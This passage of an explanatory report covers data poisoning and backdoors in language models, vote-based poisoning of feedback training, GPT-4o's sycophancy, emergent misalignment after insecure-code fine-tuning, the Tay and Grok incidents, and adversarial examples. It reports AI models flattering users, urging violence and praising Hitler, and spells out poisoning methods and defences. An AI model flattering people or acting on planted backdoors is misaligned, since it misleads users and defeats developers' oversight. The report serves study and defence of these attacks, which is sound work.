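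The attack needed far more than 250 documents. At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500 documents with the unusual string, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 1.4%, compared with 20% on a matching model with the full amount. They trained only one model at the lower level, so the exact figure is uncertain. Ordinary text had worked much better as a trigger, but they did not test it with smaller amounts of poison. Getting a model to take a harmful action after several stages of clean training may require more poison than getting a model without that training to produce gibberish.

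Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment, whereas in Graf and colleagues' work larger models lost more of the poison's effect during instruction tuning. Unlike this experiment, Graf and colleagues measured a general preference without a trigger, and they used smaller models and a simpler course of clean training. Neither trend can safely be extended to a model with a trillion parameters.

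### How well the defences work

Filtering has to be almost perfect to stop an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents. If a filter catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents, 250 remain. Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary filters to catch some gibberish and toxic text but miss most false claims.

Software that looks for unusual examples may not do much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a set of mathematics exercises with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the detection methods caught none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison and flagging nothing else.

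Filters have done better with images. Han and colleagues compare each training image with a few that experts have identified as clean or poisoned. On a standard set of small images, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks without triggers, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. But someone must first find a few poisoned examples, and in a study Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images that attackers had subtly altered without changing the labels. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images and captions that can be used without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. It weakened a range of attacks, but it sometimes removed clean data, and attackers who know how it works may be able to avoid it.

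Sometimes no single poisoned example contains anything detectable. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to unrelated questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed favourable to it. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. None of the 11 defences they tested on the data reliably stopped this, including an AI judge told exactly how the attack worked and a model that rewrote every answer.

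This attack's effect depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. So the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs isn't nearly constant for every kind of attack. This attack is unrealistic for pretraining, because the attacker has to supply a large share of the data, but it could work against a company that buys its fine-tuning examples from one supplier.

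Removing duplicates made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation because their software compared whole documents and the comments were on different pages. Software that compares shorter passages could remove identical comments, but an attacker can easily use a language model to word each one differently.

Synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages before training, is more useful. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. In examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting can therefore break many backdoors by removing the unusual string, but it would probably keep the sentence about drug D and might make it sound more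 authoritative.

Developers can also look for a backdoor, or try to disable it, after training. Souly and colleagues describe methods that search inputs for strange text, try to reconstruct the trigger, alter inputs so that the trigger no longer works, retrain or prune the model, or check its parameters for signs of a backdoor. Each method has weaknesses. For example, real inputs often contain strange text, and retraining can fail on large models. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes detected their attack, but did worse when the attack needed a trigger.

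Knowing where text came from could help before training. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments differently from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recently added text. These measures would make their attack harder but would also remove some of the ordinary conversation that models learn from. They wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes whole websites.

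For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they happen. The agent eventually has to run a command, however well an attacker hides the trigger. The operator can limit the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures would not help with a chatbot that gives bad advice about a medicine, because its only action is the answer.

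Nobody outside the large AI companies can test these attacks at full scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that the companies plant harmless backdoors in their own training data, in different amounts, and check which survive in the finished model.

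## How do feedback, fine-tuning and later edits change a model?

Instruction tuning removed much of the bias that Graf and colleagues had planted in their models during pretraining. But later stages of training also give people new ways to influence a model, in some cases just by clicking a thumbs-up button.

### How ratings become a reward

The model that predicts raters' preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback is a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, use the standard formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

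$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a fraction $p$ of raters prefers A, the best-fitting lead for A is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose 20 raters compare two replies about drug D, the fictional medicine that is dangerous with alcohol. Eleven prefer reply A, which advises asking a pharmacist, and nine prefer reply B, which says a glass of wine is fine. The log-odds in favor of A are $\ln(11/9) \approx 0.20$. Then three more raters join, and they pick B because they always choose the more direct reply. B now wins 12 to 11, and the log-odds in favor of A fall to $\ln(11/12) \approx -0.09$.

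The developer next adjusts the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B were the only possible replies and the model originally gave each half the time, the new odds of A against B would be

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would give the safe reply 88% of the time without the three extra raters and 30% of the time with them. Training can turn a narrow majority among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The three raters had this much influence only because the others were almost evenly divided. If 18 of the 20 had preferred A, reversing the result would have taken 17 extra raters.

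Developers can also turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which each rate a single answer, into a reward. Some methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

### When users rewarded flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The votes probably made this worse, because users sometimes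 favour agreeable answers.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without a fault in the main signal. Let $w$ be the weight a developer gives to users' votes:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{votes}}$$

If an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but two points lower on the votes, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score when $w$ exceeds one third. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

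OpenAI's automated tests before the update's release generally looked good, but none of its tests for deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because people in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial's good result was weak evidence because it was based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem.

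Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports an experiment that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. The votes probably contributed, but it is unknown how much.

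### Voting for a false claim

ChatGPT's users accidentally helped make it flatter everyone through their votes on its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could deliberately use such votes to plant a claim in a model's answers to all users.

The attacker can't write the model's answers, and an upvote only reinforces something the model has written. So the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true sentence or a false one, then upvotes the false sentence and downvotes the true one. Roughly even odds help because the attacker would have nothing to upvote if the model never wrote the false sentence, and training would have little to change if it always did. GPT-5 wrote the false sentence in 43% of attempts, so the prompt can get suitable answers from a commercial model. The team did the actual training on two open models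 with about 7 billion parameters.

In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 rated answers came from the attacker. One false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also put the question "What is a wag?" in the coin-flip prompt. The model's general knowledge scores hardly changed, so a routine test would probably not have revealed the attack.

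The number of malicious votes mattered more than their percentage, as with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline in 73% of cases, compared with 34% without the malicious votes.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words:

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure choice in multiple-choice questions | In open-ended answers |
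|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Even when 2,000 of 5,000 votes were malicious, the open-ended answers about the animal or the news didn't change. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to encourage something a model already does, such as writing careless code, than to override facts it has learned.

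The training method also mattered. With DPO, the false claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but it is far below 65%. The experiments show that votes can change what a model treats as fact, not only its tone. They don't show that one person could do this to ChatGPT, where the company may filter votes and there could be far more than 10,000 ordinary votes.

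### What Tay learned

The evidence only partly supports the common claim that Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, was an early example of users teaching an AI system to be racist.

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. The Verge searched Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000, and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. Anyone could make Tay copy them by telling it to "repeat after me", according to The Verge's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

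The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced how people found this command. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had baited Tay for hours without much effect. At about 16:50 on launch day, a Twitter user found the command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger first wrote that Tay had absorbed the planted text and reused it in other conversations, but withdrew that claim after finding no evidence for it.

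Some of Tay's stranger tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The blogger thought this looked like a clumsy sentence built from a large collection of text, which may have had nothing to do with that day's users.

The best support for the idea that Tay learned from abuse comes from Microsoft. In its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), the company attributed the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, gave the same explanation in 2019. But neither source includes an example of a phrase that Tay picked up from one user and repeated to another.

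The story has nevertheless become more definite over time. PromptRiskDB, a website that copies entries from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes Tay as having internalised the abuse and repeated it unprompted to innocent users. In 2016, Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned. That still seems right, because the documented part of the attack used a command that worked immediately and needed no training.

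### Fine-tuning on harmless and harmful examples

A company that fine-tunes a model can weaken its safety training by accident. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trace this finding to Qi and colleagues (2023), who showed that fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a later estimate that fine-tuning on harmless data raises the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in models of the standard design.

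Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples about one narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The team, which first reported the effect in 2025, calls it emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

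Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the examples. Other teams have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. If the company behind the drug D chatbot fine-tuned it on enough wrong answers about medicines, its behaviour might get worse on other subjects too.

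Developers can apply the finding about intent through inoculation prompting, which adds instructions to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks requested. Schreiber and Goldstein report that another team used it to cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, although suitable prompts could still bring back much of the behaviour.

#### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the selected questions exaggerated the rate. On 48 questions that the original team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two were the only instruction-tuned open models above 200 billion parameters that they tested. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable.

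They also saved copies of the models during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, a saved copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any statistically significant misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point would have avoided most of the problem. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in their tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, task performance kept improving after the misalignment began.

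Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models, but their method is hard to apply in practice. They identified the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. A company would have such a copy only if it already knew its data were bad, in which case it could just remove the bad data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved behaviour elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. So early stopping may work mainly because the model learns less from the bad examples.

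#### Where it appears and how to measure it

The misalignment tends to be worse on questions that are closer to the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured this distance in the original model's internal representation and found an average correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer, across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. A developer who fine-tunes on code and tests only with ordinary conversation may therefore miss some of the misalignment.

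Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data and compared most of the models with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

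Repairing a finished model may only partly work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Adjusting its internal calculations towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

### Poisoning two stages of training

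Fine-tuning examples and ratings often come from different suppliers, so an attacker might be able to reach both. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests when the user added a certain phrase. They replaced refusals with harmful answers wherever the phrase appeared in the fine-tuning data, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the comparison data.

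Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate to almost zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone. But it came back when the team also poisoned some of the preference comparisons. The table shows DPO results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned comparisons | Backdoor success |
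|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the stages works better than putting it all in one. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of poisoned examples, and the difference between 92.8% and 100% is small.

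The evidence is stronger for training with a reward model. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data failed, and so did poisoning only the comparisons, even when as much as 5% of them were poisoned. Poisoning both worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but not on the smallest. A company that tested each dataset's effect separately could have approved both.

Clean training can still help, depending on when it happens. When Sanderson and colleagues put a round of clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, the backdoor mostly disappeared and did not return. They also tested two independent attackers with different trigger phrases, and when a prompt contained both phrases, the later attacker's poison had more influence. Souly and colleagues also nearly eliminated a backdoor with clean fine-tuning, but later training might still have revived it.

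### Changing the finished system

An attacker who can replace the model file doesn't need to influence the developer's training. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* includes both further training and direct edits to a model's parameters, and notes that the change may affect only particular topics or facts. In an exercise called PoisonGPT, researchers put an altered model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name that resembled the original publisher's. According to PromptRiskDB, the altered model was as effective as the original, which made the change difficult to detect. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers disclosed the change. The exercise showed that people could have downloaded the model and built it into their products.

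A chatbot's behaviour can also change without any change to its model. This happened at least twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone edited Grok's standing instructions without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about other things began to get replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim.

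xAI said that whoever made the edit had got around its review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. In February, another unapproved edit had briefly stopped Grok from using sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed a rogue employee.

In the more serious July incident, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which lines had caused the behavior, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context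 of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these instructions made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

xAI had at first given a different emphasis. In a statement that CBS News quotes, it promised to ban hate speech before Grok posts and to update the model "where training could be improved". The later account treated the fault as separate from the language model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, since developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. His comments appear in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Both explanations can be right, because an instruction to match the tone of a hateful post only causes trouble if the model is willing and able to do it.

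The May edit was deliberate interference by someone with access to the system. The July failure was incidental if xAI's account is correct, but that account rests on the company's own experiments. Both edits reached Grok at nearly the same point in the system, and xAI could reverse them quickly because the model itself hadn't changed.

### How well the safeguards work

A company can check its paid raters by giving them some questions with known answers and comparing their choices with those of other raters. This should catch careless raters and clumsy attackers, but it would not catch the three raters in the drug D example, because nine of the original 20 had made the same choice. For medical questions, asking a pharmacist would be better than hiring more people without medical training.

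A company that trains on users' votes can limit how many it counts from each account and discard votes on prompts that dictate the possible answers. This would make the coin-flip attack harder, but an attacker could open more accounts or reword the prompts. Hillel and colleagues leave defences to future research. These measures would not have helped with GPT-4o, because its users were voting honestly.

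Reducing the weight of feedback helps against both problems. In the calculation above, the honest answer wins as long as $w$ stays below one third. But the developer has to know roughly how strongly votes favour the wrong answer, and too low a weight would throw away useful complaints. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a sensible plan, though satisfaction is harder to measure than clicks. For mathematics or code, developers can often use automatic checks instead of ratings. Sanderson and colleagues consider this essentially immune to poisoned preferences, but no program can check whether a reply to an anxious patient is kind or sensible.

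After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials go well. That closes one gap, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest also testing subjects and formats well outside the training task, and the two-stage attack suggests testing the finished model after all its training. Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger. For example, Betley and colleagues produced models that became misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. The July failure came from software around Grok's model, so xAI would have had to test the whole chatbot after each software update to catch it.

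Digital signatures protect model files well against changes made after signing. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone who downloads it can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has altered even one parameter since the signing, the check fails. Signatures don't protect against earlier changes, as PromptRiskDB notes, so a publisher can unknowingly sign a model that was poisoned during training. A lookalike publisher can also sign its own altered model with its own key, so the person downloading it has to check whose signature it is.

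xAI responded to the July incident by removing the old code and publishing Grok's new instructions. This lets outsiders notice a strange line, provided that the published instructions are the ones Grok actually receives.

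## How can an input mislead a trained model without changing it?

An attacker can mislead a trained model by changing only its input, whereas poisoned data, malicious votes and edited instructions change the system before a user's question arrives. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Most of the research uses images, because a program can change every pixel a little without changing what a person sees.

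### How an attacker finds the right change

Training looks for parameters that make the loss small. To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the parameters $\theta$ fixed and looks for the small change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the correct answer and $\delta_j$ is the change to feature $j$, such as the brightness of one pixel. No feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write the limit as a fraction such as 4/255, which lets each value change by up to four steps.

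An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate how the loss responds to all the pixels in a single calculation, then refine the altered image in small steps. An attacker without them can send altered inputs and observe the outputs, or make adversarial examples for a different model and try them on the target. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that models with different designs and training data often get the same altered inputs wrong, so keeping the parameters secret is only a partial defence.

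### Why tolerance of noise is not enough

Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each from 0 to 1, and gives each one a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the weighted features and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. One input scores 1, so the model outputs "yes".

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight by $e$ and raises every feature with a negative weight by $e$. All the changes push the score in the same direction, so it falls by

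$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times e = 100e$$

Random noise of the same size raises or lowers each feature by $e$ with equal probability. Most of these changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times e = e$$

Deliberately chosen changes of just over 0.01 per feature are enough to reverse the model's answer. Random noise of that size would move the score by about 0.01, and a tester could add it a million times without seeing a mistake. The noise would have to be as large as a feature's whole range to reverse the answer even one time in six.

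The attacker's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the advantage would be about 388.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise left the error rate at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

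They argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like this linear model. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are much less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic shows that a linear model can be vulnerable, but real networks probably have other weaknesses.

### From road signs to chatbots

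In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They used the parameters of a normally trained classifier to design stickers that would mislead it from many distances and angles. The backdoor described earlier also used a sticker, but it required tampering with the training data.

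The classifier misread the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the team had built the classifier themselves and cropped each image around the sign by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the attack produced the intended answer about 70% of the time.

Attacks like this have worked much less well on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four car models, using attacks designed on other AI models. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source AI model and car. Two worked every time and 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

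Part of the explanation may be that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the attacker therefore has to succeed every time the car could detect it. Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the stickers work 90% of the time. The probability of hiding the sign all 20 times is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a fake sign. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10% chance of working, the car will detect the fake sign at least once 88% of the time.

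Multimodal models, which read images as well as text, have been easier targets. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that ten commercial models described something else. The attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, without access to the models' parameters. An AI model judged whether each attack had worked. Each pixel could change by up to 16/255 of its full range, four times the usual limit for testing on photographs. Halving that limit cut the average success rate on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning did not reliably protect models. The attack worked on GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% with a high level of it.

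These attacks change what the model recognizes in the picture, unlike instructions hidden in text, which the model reads correctly and then follows. The models also received the image files directly, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work when viewed through a moving camera.

### Changes that nobody chose

Bad weather, motion blur and ordinary objects in unusual positions can also cause errors. Fog can do more damage than random noise, even though nobody designs it to cause errors, because it changes many pixels in the same direction. Suppose 5,500 weights in the linear model are positive and 4,500 are negative. Fog that brightens every feature by $e$ moves the score by $10e$, which is ten times the typical effect of random noise and a tenth of the effect of the attack. Fog also doesn't have to be subtle, so $e$ can be much larger than an attacker would choose.

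Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. It is especially harmful when the model relies on a spurious cue, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model may use the grass to recognise them and miss a cow on a beach.

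Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a model on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new patients from both and on patients in Indiana. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

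| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Much of the model's 0.931 score probably came from recognising the hospital. The model did no better within either of its original hospitals than in Indiana, so the drop to 0.815 doesn't show that it became worse at reading X-rays in a new place. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test, and another model could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

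The team tested this explanation by changing how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training images. A tenfold difference between hospitals improved the model's score on new patients from the same hospitals but not on patients in Indiana. The Indiana result is imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. This happened even when the training dataset came from a single region, which the researchers had expected to mean fewer shortcuts.

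Newer medical models are still sensitive to equipment. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on images of the same 384 breast cancer slides from five scanners. Because the slides were identical, any difference had to come from the scanning. The models' AUC mostly stayed about the same, but their calibration (how well the predicted probabilities matched the real frequencies) changed.

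An AUC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If a new scanner raised every patient's predicted risk by ten percentage points, the ranking would stay the same. But a hospital that orders another test whenever the predicted risk is above 50% would start testing more people.

Larger and newer models were not consistently more robust. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, also found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested, using data from 34 medical centres. Their corrections considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but didn't remove it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning models on matching images of the same tissue from different scanners and stains.

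### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attacker's search into the training of the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as two nested problems. With the notation used above, it is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

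For each example, the training program looks for the permitted change that most increases the model's loss, then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the altered example right. If the highest loss that any permitted change can cause is low enough, no permitted change can mislead the model on that example.

The program isn't guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are hard to find with the same kind of search, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

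The training also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside the limit, such as stickers or thick fog. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack in which worst-case robustness was below random guessing.

The search makes training slower. With three search steps per example, training takes roughly four times as much computing. It also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024. The first two datasets in the table contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000. The last column includes only models for which Bunzel had the accuracy of a normally trained model of exactly the same design.

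| Dataset and limit | Average accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best models do better than these averages. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four strong ImageNet models that scored 71.0% to 79.7% on ordinary images and 42.2% to 62.3% under attack. An app that sorts holiday photographs would gain little from this protection, but a filter for illegal images might need it despite the extra mistakes.

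Reznik and colleagues also tested whether such models classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images that pairs of the four models classified differently, and 60 people chose between the two answers. Each model's answer matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one model in a pair matched each choice, so this result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds.

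The better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained models that were not used to make the images. Their classifications matched people's 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore resist small changes and still classify unfamiliar images differently from people.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers.

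A small change to the original image can't alter the result much, because the noisy copies of the altered image would be largely the same as those of the original. If a fraction $p$ of the copies get the winning answer, that answer is safe against any change with a length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.32.

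That guarantee is small. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, which is 19 times the guaranteed length. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee, but it also hides details the model needs and so lowers its ordinary accuracy. The system has to classify many copies of each image, and because it estimates $p$ from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee also covers only whether an answer is stable, so a system can certify a wrong answer.

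### Are adversarial examples mistakes or real patterns?

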